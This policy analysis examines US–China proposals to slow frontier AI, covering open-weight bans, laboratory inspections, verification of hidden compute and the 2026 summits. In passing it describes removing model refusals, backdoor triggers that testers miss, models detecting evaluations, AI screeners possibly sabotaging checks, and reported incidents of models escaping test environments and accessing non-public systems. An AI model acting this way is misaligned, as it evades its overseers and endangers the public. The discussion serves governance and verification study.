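AI 2040 proposes making such discoveries rarer. Companies would have to share their methods, which would give them less reason to invest in new ones, and the two governments would ban lines of research that looked too dangerous. The sharing requirement is probably not enough by itself, because a company still profits from being first, and researchers like to publish. Romeo Dean, who led the plan's work on verification, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

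Regulators may be unable to enforce the deal. One critic imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper on a dataset for making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. By the time the American regulator, with 200 staff and a backlog of complaints, has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. The critic doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress by more than half, and would rather dismantle the chip factories.

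If regulation fails, the difference between publishing methods and publishing weights gradually disappears. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, the $8 million cost of training Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 would fall to about $6,000 by January 2030, close to what it now costs to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Anyone who wanted a model that capable without refusals could then train one from the published methods.

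Small developers would probably not get the full gain, for the reason Davidson gave: many methods save less computation in small training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the transformer's advantage over an older network design was equivalent to using about 6 times as much computation in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 28 times in runs of 10¹⁷. That supports the authors' bet for a decade or so, but not indefinitely. Alexander writes that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, a deal between countries that distrust each other becomes impossible.

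### Putting nearly all AI use on monitored computers

1a3orn objects to the ban on privacy grounds. Plan A's monitors would have physical access to the data centres that customers' conversations pass through. By the 2030s, people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. With no new advanced open models, they would have to do all this on computers that governments can watch.

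The plan does offer "zero data retention", meaning the operator keeps no record of a conversation. 1a3orn reports that the plan would guarantee this for only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with a partial, probabilistic version for another 100 million and none for up to 100 billion. By the hosting estimates for K3, the fully private chips could serve about 22 million people a day if people used them only for chat. 1a3orn also sees nothing in the plan that would make either government keep its promise, although the plan has elaborate penalties for leaving the deal.

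Several people replied that this would change less than 1a3orn feared. The American government can already access conversations on closed models and large cloud services, and few people run a model at home. Kokotajlo argued that surveillance would be even worse under three of the alternatives to Plan A, Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would be at the frontier and the public would know less about how AIs work. He conceded there was a serious case that Plan S, a shutdown of frontier AI development, would be less frightening in this respect. One commenter expected companies in different countries to compete on privacy, since they could no longer compete much on ability.

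1a3orn answered that open weights also protect people who don't run them at home. A medium-sized company can run a model on its own servers, and some small hosts sell privacy as their main product. Strong encryption is useful in a similar way. Most people never deliberately choose it, but they can switch to it if they need to, and once enough people use it, using it is no longer suspicious. But 1a3orn thought locally run open models were unlikely to survive an intelligence explosion under any plan, because governments would ban them. The loss of privacy is a real drawback of the ban, but it may therefore not be a reason to prefer no deal.

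### Would the plan work without the ban?

Kokotajlo conceded in a reply to 1a3orn that "Plan A would still work OK without the open-weights ban" and with much more private use. By "work OK" he meant that it would still be better than the alternatives proposed so far, which is a lower standard than keeping the original plan's level of safety.

Without the ban, most people would still have too few chips to train new frontier models. Companies would train them in monitored data centres, below the agreed ceiling, and could then publish them. The lag between closed and open models could disappear, but models would still be below the ceiling when published. What happened after publication would depend on how many chips people had outside those data centres. The table uses the earlier hosting estimates for K3, and future models may need more or fewer chips.

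| Chips outside monitored sites | Possible owner | K3-sized agents they could run | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | a criminal gang | about 37 | removing refusals |
| 10,000 | a rich company or a government | about 15,000 | a project like Composer 2.5 in three months |
| 500,000 | the secret project in Plan A | about 770,000 | the same in about two days, if the work divides perfectly |

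The gang's 24 chips would be far too few to push a frontier model much further, so the ceiling would hold in the sense that matters for a takeoff. But it would not prevent misuse. When someone objected that terrorists would engineer pandemics, one of the plan's authors agreed that they probably would eventually, and added "maybe that's OK". The plan's biological defences might prevent the worst outcomes in the early 2030s, and later the robot economy might make people safer still by "rendering the biosphere unnecessary". This reasoning relies heavily on defences that nobody has built. If companies could publish weights from 2029, they might also release them before the defences were ready.

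The secret project is the greater problem for the concession. One reader of the plan's branch about a hidden Chinese project understood that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. The author who replied didn't dispute the dates. On those dates, nearly all of the delay comes before expert-level AI, and superintelligence follows about a year later. The monitored data centres reach expert level in the mid-2030s. If a company published the weights of an expert-level model in 2036, the secret project could download them instead of spending years developing its own. It could then perhaps have superintelligence by 2037, three years before the monitored projects were ready to build it safely.

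Plan A could allow open weights only for models that are poor at AI research. AI 2040 already calls for the Consortium, the group of countries in the deal, to release AIs with that weakness. The weakness could last on a monitored server, where customers can't retrain the model. It would be much less secure in downloaded weights, because a secret project with half a million chips could use reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming and AI research.

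Kokotajlo's concession is therefore reasonable for models well short of automating AI research, provided governments can cope with the misuse. It fails for the models of the mid-2030s, at least on AI 2040's estimates for a secret project. The plan could do without a ban in 2029 if open models were still weak enough, but it would need one before the ceiling reached expert level.

### Terms for Beijing and terms for Washington

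AI 2040 predicts that China will agree because it is losing, and an enforced tie would be better for Beijing than the United States building superintelligence first. 1a3orn doubts that Chinese leaders will see it this way. The American lead was about eight months at the time, and China was ahead in batteries, robots, power plants and many other industries. A confident, rising country might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect.

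Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, testified to Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, which supports this doubt. If they mainly want AI for industry and services, lagging the frontier by a few months will seem tolerable. Kokotajlo admitted that the argument for Chinese consent would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

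Another reader objected that Plan A treats China as one actor. The reader argued that a deal might make ordinary Chinese people far richer while weakening Xi Jinping and his circle, who would decide whether to sign. Someone replied that those leaders would be in greater danger if America won the AI race, but conceded that the leaders didn't yet see AI that way.

The two countries would also need a way to settle disputes, and 1a3orn argues that the plan lacks one. In the plan's story for 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but the Americans want a ban. The President and Xi "bargain and threaten" until Xi gives in. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose, and that muddling through with full information would still be better than the present.

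More structure would be hard to agree on. With only two members, a vote can end in a tie, and neither country would let others break it. 1a3orn expects that any procedure the US accepted would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by giving both countries a veto, but then either can block a decision the other considers urgent.

Open weights would make the lack of a procedure more dangerous. The two leaders in the story can argue for weeks about a training method because regulators can still halt its use in the data centres. If a company published a model overnight, the two countries could negotiate only the punishment, and destroying the world's newest data centres would be far out of proportion to one release. The countries would need to agree in advance on who may approve publication.

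Many Americans oppose the tie that is supposed to attract Beijing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese government, which could use powerful AI for repression and to change the balance of power. Total research transparency would give Chinese laboratories the American companies' methods, and *AI 2040* expects those companies and much of the executive branch to dislike it. The ban would also meet resistance. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem, not on a single frontier model.

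AI 2040 includes a fallback that Washington might find easier to accept. Researchers would work inside guarded sites, American and Chinese auditors would watch them, and the public would get edited reports. AI 2040's very rough guess is that 47% of new methods would still leak, compared with 67% under full transparency. Getting the figure down to 14% would mean forbidding the researchers to leave or communicate with anyone outside. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wrote that the plan doesn't depend on full transparency and could work with a more limited version. But the guarded sites would still give Chinese auditors a close view of American research, and an American president would have to explain why the arrangement was worth giving up the lead.

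## Inspecting laboratories or inspecting published models: does a deal need a closed rival?

AI 2040's fallback would put Chinese auditors inside guarded American research sites. In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that inspectors could start work in ordinary company offices, without new technology. They call this whole-lab inspection. Two months earlier, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that the easiest AI models to check are the ones anyone can download.

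Inspectors are most useful at companies that keep their models secret, while outside testers need companies that publish them. China has both kinds of company. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), and Alibaba publishes most but not all of its Qwen models. The Chinese side of a deal would therefore be more mixed than the single closed project in AI 2027, and it is not obvious which would be easier to hold to an agreement.

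### Inspectors inside the companies

Under whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to offices and data centres. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing, but could not change anything. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and log experiments to keep track of computing time. Inspectors could have AI agents search the records for possible violations and then question the staff involved.

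Inspectors trying to prevent an intelligence explosion would first check whether the jobs using the most computing power were research into stronger AI. They could limit how long AI agents work without a person, monitor how much computing power a company uses to run its own models internally, and stop AIs from launching training runs. They could also see which skills a post-training dataset is meant to teach. A deal could then allow training for safety or medicine and forbid training for other skills, which isn't possible with a limit on FLOP alone.

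Choussat and Khoja would also have inspectors measure how much a model improves in post-training and block its deployment if it improves too much. This is harder than they suggest. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, warns that nobody can yet establish the most a model can do, and that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

The case for human inspectors is strongest if governments want a deal soon. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that cheats could get around monitoring devices in or near the chips until engineers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International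 Agreements About AI Development*, also think low-tech methods would be critical in the near term.

Auditors with less access have struggled. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, an employee of METR describes questioning OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to show that each question was relevant to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. A friend of the employee compared this to auditing a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. Inspectors who could read the logs would not have to rely on such answers, though they would still need the logs to be complete.

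#### Why the loss of trade secrets might be tolerable

Inspectors would learn a lot about how a rival builds its AI. Choussat and Khoja accept this because they think governments can steal most of that information anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and post breakthroughs on company-wide chat, and a foreign government can bribe an insider or hack the network. A report covered in Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reached a similar conclusion about American data centres.

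American companies are vulnerable to theft, but they haven't lost all their secrets. China's open models still trail American ones by about half a year. A shortage of chips explains part of the gap, but the gap would probably be smaller if every American method reached China within weeks. American companies would therefore lose something by being inspected, and Friedman points out that each country would have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

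An exchange of inspectors would be particularly uneven if Chinese laboratories kept publishing their models. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can already study its architecture, so Moonshot has fewer secrets than OpenAI. Chinese inspectors in San Francisco would probably learn more than American inspectors in Beijing. If Chinese laboratories kept their models closed, China would have more secrets to offer in return.

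### Testing what anyone can download

Loke studies China's AI policy, and Casper led the review of open technical problems in open-weight safety. Their argument in The Wire China starts from the fact that anyone can download a published model. An American tester can ask a Chinese model for help with hacking or biological weapons, and retrain it to see whether its safeguards last, without visiting China or trusting the developer. A Chinese tester can do the same with OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed developer, however, could show testers one version of a model and sell customers another.

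Both countries already do some of this work. CAISI tests DeepSeek's models, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical and policy experts from the two countries, advised by their leading developers. The group could then write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and later help set limits for closed models.

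They would be starting almost from nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, found large differences in safety practices between developers and between countries, and no commonly adopted standards. Loke and Casper also warn that either government may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. If every leading Chinese model happened to fail a test that every leading American one passed, Beijing would probably see the test as another trade restriction.

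#### What the weights cannot show

Testing a published model doesn't show what else its developer has. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced AI systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. A laboratory could publish a harmless model while running a much stronger one on its own servers. Beijing would have more reason to worry about this than Washington, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Chinese officials who tested gpt-oss would learn almost nothing about what Anthropic or OpenAI was running internally.

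Testers can also miss hidden behavior in the model they have. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase or situation. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never find it, even with the weights. Inspectors who watched the training would have a better chance of noticing the trigger.

Testers also cannot foresee everything that later fine-tuning will bring out. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3's large gain in hacking from the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a test of GLM-5.2 on release day would have badly underestimated how well that base model could hack after further training. Testers can do some fine-tuning themselves, but this only shows the minimum the model can reach, because someone else may train it for longer or find a better method. A shared standard would need to state how much fine-tuning testers must try, and set the permitted ability well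 below the level that governments fear.

### Three promises and two kinds of rival

Suppose the United States and China promise not to run large unapproved training runs, do forbidden research, or release models above a set capability level. China could be a closed rival, as in AI 2027, with one state-controlled project in a few known data centres. Or it could be an open rival, closer to the China of 2026, with several competing laboratories that publish most of their strong models.

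| Promise | Which rival makes cheating easier to detect? | Which makes the promise easier to enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| No large unapproved training run | little difference | closed, mainly because of third countries |
| No forbidden research | closed, once AI can do the research | closed |
| No release above a set ability | open | closed |

#### No large unapproved training run

Training a model takes the same chips whether or not the developer later publishes it. Inspectors can watch the known data centres in either case, so the main danger is a site they don't know about. Choussat and Khoja expect suppliers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use to reveal any large hidden project. Sales records should show how many chips exist, but not always where they are. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

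Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight sets of proposals and concluded that hidden sites are the part of verification most likely to fail. Like MIRI's team, they think investigators can mostly find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. In the one study behind that figure, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. If a government were actively hiding a site, investigators could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

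The table combines their descriptions of such sites with the chip speed assumed earlier for Composer 2.5. The training times are for MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and for 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used.

| H100-equivalents | What an observer might see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | a very large facility, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |
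| 10,000 | large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A hidden site with 10,000 chips could therefore exceed MIRI's ceiling in three days, but it would need most of a year to train a frontier model from scratch. If its owners downloaded K3's published weights, they could skip much of that work, go straight to post-training and finish a project the size of Composer 2.5 in about three months. Open models let the owners do more before anyone finds the site, though they don't make it harder to find.

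A new release can also expose a violation. Outsiders can estimate how much computation went into it, as Epoch did for Kimi K2.5, and a surprisingly capable model might reveal a training run that inspectors had missed. But this would catch only careless violators, because a government hiding a forbidden model would not publish it.

Enforcement inside China would differ little between the two cases, because Beijing could order Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba to stop, just as it could cut the power to a single national project. The difference is greater abroad. If China publishes its models, any company with 10,000 chips can start from one of them, so the deal has to cover that company too. A company in a third country would have to build its own strong model first if both countries kept their strongest models closed.

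#### No forbidden research

Scher lists 28 measures that could help inspectors find forbidden research inside a known laboratory. AI systems could screen the laboratory's code, though inspectors would have to be sure that those systems were competent and not sabotaging the checks. Resident auditors have a good precedent, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also examine large training runs for new methods, which would catch a secret group that developed a method on its own chips and then borrowed a monitored data centre to use it at scale.

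But much research needs very few chips. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett that found developers had worked out about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The problem is less severe because many methods need testing at scale and skilled researchers are scarce. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but stresses that this is speculative.

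Capable open models would make that shortage matter much less. To automate forbidden research, a secret group would generally need both unmonitored chips and the weights of an AI good enough to do the work. If such weights are on the internet, the group only needs the chips.

Detection would become harder for the same reason. Any member of a secret team of 200 people could become a whistleblower, and governments can interview them or notice that they have left their old jobs. Five engineers supervising a thousand copies of a model would leave much less for investigators to find. By the earlier hosting estimates, a thousand agents using a trillion-parameter model would need about 200 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten's methods would probably miss a site that small.

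A closed rival could do the same work with a secret internal model. In a declared laboratory, inspectors could use software to screen what the AI agents write. Screening would be difficult, and staff or the agents might disguise the output, but inspectors would at least know which machines to watch.

Open laboratories have one advantage before a deal begins, because outsiders can learn their methods from their technical reports. MIRI's draft would largely remove that advantage, since it forbids publishing the research that inspectors would most want to know about.

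#### No release above a set ability

Governments would hardly need inspectors to notice a forbidden open release, because anyone could download the model and start testing it within hours. If a rival kept its models closed, both governments would know which ones were on sale, but they could easily miss a stronger one that a company or an army was using in secret.

Even so, a visible release may not reveal who was responsible. If an unknown account uploaded the weights of a Chinese model, Beijing could blame thieves, perhaps correctly. The two governments would then have to argue about whether the release was deliberate while people around the world downloaded the file.

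By then, enforcement would have failed, since nobody can recall the copies. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on a dangerous open model would still keep ordinary businesses away from it. He wants cooperation with China because the ban could not easily reach users and data centres abroad. Such cooperation would reduce the number of users, but it would not make the weights secret again.

A limit on releases therefore has to work before publication, while the weights are still secret and the main advantage Loke and Casper describe does not yet exist. Foreign testers have to trust the developer, use whatever access it gives them, or go inside its laboratory. British and American testers were in this position when they examined K3 before its weights came out.

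A deal could require developers to give a joint team the weights at a secure site for, say, a month before release. The team could fine-tune the model and later check that the published file matches the one it tested. This would be narrower than inspecting a whole lab, since it would cover only models that a company wants to publish. It might suit Moonshot, which would lose few secrets by showing foreigners weights that it plans to give away.

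The Chinese government would also need the power to stop a release. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by the legal scholar Chen Bing. Under it, developers could release basic models after filing paperwork, would need a security assessment for frontier models, and generally could not publish models that affect national security. As of August, the proposal had not become law.

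Not everyone in China thinks tighter control is needed. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people can run them at a scale that would threaten China and because the United States already has better ones. This may be true of threats from other states, but it is less reassuring about criminals, since 24 chips are enough to run K3.

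If Beijing did adopt such rules, it could keep a promise about releases far more easily. But enforcing them would also make China a partly closed rival. Foreign testers would lose free access to its strongest models, the ones they most need to examine, and the United States would need inspectors to get the information it used to get by downloading them.

### One closed project or several laboratories

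A single Chinese project would give Washington one organisation to inspect and one authority to hold responsible, but it would save less work than it seems. China has at least six leading developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), and placing auditors in each would be a much smaller job than placing inspectors in every American nuclear plant. Beijing also has enough power over private companies to make them accept inspectors. A single project would help most if Chinese laboratories would otherwise defy their government, and there is little evidence that they would.

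The stronger consideration is that a centralized state project may be easier to hide from inspectors. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* suggests that merging several projects might make AI easier to protect, because there would be fewer places to attack. The same security measures can also keep inspectors out. Commercial laboratories need customers, investors and new staff, so they advertise what they can do, and their employees talk and change jobs. A state project with carefully vetted staff on a guarded site could avoid most of this exposure. Its employees might also be more loyal and so less likely to become whistleblowers.

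A national project would probably have military work too. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objected that inspectors would never see classified sites and that security agencies would resist giving up an important advantage. A co-author replied that governments could track the chips and could sabotage any site that refused inspection, even without knowing what happened there. He compared this to nuclear enrichment, where refusing to admit inspectors can lead to pressure and even to the destruction of the plant.

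The comparison works best for very large data centres. A site with 10,000 chips might occupy only about 2,000 square metres, which could make it hard to find and sabotage. Attacking a site in China or the United States would also mean attacking a nuclear power. An estimate by the AI 2040 team, quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*, suggests that even with chip tracking and competent American enforcement, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power to a secret project without leaving unambiguous evidence. AI 2040 expects there to be 200 million H100-equivalents by 2029, so this would be 200,000 to 2.8 million of them.

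China could run a secret state project even if it also had several commercial laboratories. Friedman doubts that China's political system could provide independent audits or truthful disclosure of military work, however many companies there are. But a secret project would have to recruit from those companies, and inspectors inside them could notice if good researchers or large numbers of chips disappeared. If China first moved all its best researchers to one guarded site, as in AI 2027, inspectors would lose that source of warning.

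A deal therefore doesn't need China to merge its laboratories into one closed project, but both countries would have to keep models above the agreed limit unpublished and let inspectors see what their companies do with them. China's laboratories could continue to compete and to publish weaker models, which foreign testers could still download. The limit would have to be low enough that a weaker model could not do the work inspectors were trying to prevent, even after others had fine-tuned it.

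## The US–China talks of 2026 and what each side would give up

The American and Chinese governments would have to want a deal before inspectors could enter any laboratory. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but did not agree to slow AI development or restrict open weights.

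### The Beijing summit in May

The two governments had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The planned second round of talks did not take place after Trump returned to office.

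Before the Beijing summit, the Wall Street Journal reported that both sides were considering regular talks on several risks. The Daily Signal lists them as AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. Both sides were therefore already concerned about misuse of open models two months before Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the main American voice on the subject, said during the summit that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The immediate worry was Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model. No developer can keep published weights from criminals, so Bessent's protocol, taken literally, would also have ended open releases above some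 level of ability, though neither government drew that conclusion in public.

The summit produced little on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that China announced an AI dialogue but gave no date, and that a week later Washington had issued no similar statement. The US Trade Representative said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls.

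### The Chengdu statement and the calls to slow down

On 23 July, ministers from the 21 members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, issued a joint statement in Chengdu, China. The United States and China both signed it. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that the ministers backed open-source models built with "strong security assurance". In a statement from its high-level forum on AI a day later, APEC used the same phrase and encouraged its members to support open-source models with such assurance "through development and deployment".

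The sentence encourages assurance but doesn't require it, and it doesn't define assurance, name a test or distinguish a small translation model from K3. It also includes assurance during deployment, which a developer can't provide once other people are running the model.

Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told The News International that the phrase gives hesitant governments a way to test and use open models. That is probably the phrase's main effect, and it suits China, which chaired the meeting and has the most capable open models. The United States gave up little by signing. The next day, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

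Also in July, employees of AI companies published a letter on pacing AI development. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reports that by mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slower pace too. Their calls followed incidents in which unreleased models had escaped from test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Neither group could commit a government to anything, but the executives' statements weakened the objection that the leading American companies would all fight a slowdown.

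### The dialogue and the warning channel

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, where the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents.

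The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and announced that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese announcement, carried in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), kept "artificial intelligence". The difference is mostly about Trump's taste in words, but it shows how little text the two sides shared.

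The channel has larger gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents governments should report or what either side must do after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

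Open weights also make incidents harder to report. A closed developer can report an incident because it runs the model. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. If someone in a third country uses a downloaded copy of K3 to attack a bank, Moonshot may never find out, in which case Beijing would have nothing to report. The channel could still help afterwards by letting China explain that it was not behind an attack that used a Chinese model.

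Both governments also limited what the dialogue could lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. MIRI's draft and AI 2040's Plan A both start with a US–China agreement and then extend it to other countries. The American objection would prevent that extension, while China's preference would give those countries a say from the start.

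### Shenzhen, and the missing November round

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the American side to use the next round to bring up safety checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions. The checks are more relevant to open models, but China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention them.

By 17 November the governments had announced no date for the round. News reports up to early December mention no separate session or results, so the round may not have taken place. Trump and Xi did meet on 19 November, while in Shenzhen for an APEC summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

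It is hard to tell how much the two sides agreed on. In the same interview, Bessent applied the rule first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations, which would leave out most uses of AI in war. The Chinese account, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement but reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than either account but doesn't describe the guardrails. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

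None of the published texts from 2026 commits either country to limiting training, research or the release of weights. None allows inspections, requires models to pass a test or sets a penalty for breaking a commitment. The duty to report incidents is also only an expectation until the governments define what counts as an incident.

### What China gains by publishing

Chinese companies' open models bring China users it could not easily reach otherwise. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that developers abroad build applications with these models and make specialised versions of them because they perform well and cost little or nothing. The tools and cloud services that go with the models may spread as well. A company that has built its software around Qwen is more likely to choose the next Qwen model.

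Open models also help China's diplomacy. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after K3's launch, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Because its partners can keep and alter an open model, China has an advantage over a government whose companies offer subscriptions.

Publishing weights also gives Chinese companies a partial way around American chip controls. In spring 2026 the United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200s each. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. By the earlier hosting estimates, a company that bought its full allowance and used none of the chips for training could serve K3 to about 17 million people a day if they only chatted with it. Once the weights are public, hosts in other countries can serve far more people on chips that China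 was never allowed to buy.

This helps with running models but not with training them. Amazon's hosting of GLM-5.3 doesn't let Moonshot train K3's successor on Amazon's chips. Open releases therefore make chip controls less effective at limiting China's influence than at slowing its research.

#### How much restraint would cost

How much Chinese companies would lose from a limit on releases depends on how high the limit is. Much of the known use of Chinese models, including Airbnb's assistant and the national projects in Abu Dhabi and Singapore, involves fairly modest models. A limit just above K3 would not affect any of that use. The companies would mainly lose the attention and outside hosting that each new top model attracts.

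Beijing could still object that such a limit would be lopsided. If it covered only published weights, Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling stronger closed models worldwide, using far more chips than their Chinese competitors have. Moonshot would have to serve its best model itself, and it ran out of capacity within three days of launching K3. China would therefore have good reason to demand something in return, such as more chips or a limit on closed models too.

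The table sets out what each government would give up under the main terms that a slowdown might include.

| Possible term | Main cost to China | Main cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No open release above a set ability | foreign users and hosts for its best models | its own plans for a strong open model |
| Shared ceiling on closed and open models | the chance to overtake | its lead, once China reaches the ceiling |
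| Halt to nearly all further training | remaining behind for as long as the halt lasts | sales and investment that depend on better models |
| Foreign inspectors in laboratories | secrecy about state and military work | the same, and more of its companies' trade secrets |
| Looser American chip controls | greater dependence on American suppliers | part of its advantage in computing power |

Beijing might restrict releases for its own reasons, without any deal. Its officials discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and others in July. Washington would then get fewer dangerous models on the internet without conceding anything. But China could still develop stronger models in private, so the restrictions would do more to prevent misuse than to slow a race.

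### Who has leverage

Salib and Goldstein argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. They want the United States to seek a mutual deal by threatening "throttling", which could mean restricting China's supply of chips, its access to rented computing power abroad, or trade more broadly.

Salib and Goldstein's condition favours Plan A over MIRI's draft. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would keep its existing closed models and China would keep K3 and GLM-5.3, and neither could legally do enough further training to change which country is ahead. China would stay half a year behind until better methods let it catch up within the training limit, and the draft restricts research into such methods. Plan A's shared ceiling would let China draw level, which is just what many Americans dislike about it.

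A threat works only if Beijing fears it and believes that agreeing will remove it, and both are doubtful. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Chinese officials could conclude that the controls will come whatever they sign. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

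China also seems less desperate for American chips than it was. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence on export controls in May partly to Beijing's growing self-sufficiency. Chinese-made AI chips made up more than 41% of domestic shipments in 2025, according to Fudan University. Bessent said in November that they were probably "many years behind", which may be true of the best chips. But China has some reason to put up with a shortage while it builds its own chip industry, because the shortage gives Chinese manufacturers customers.

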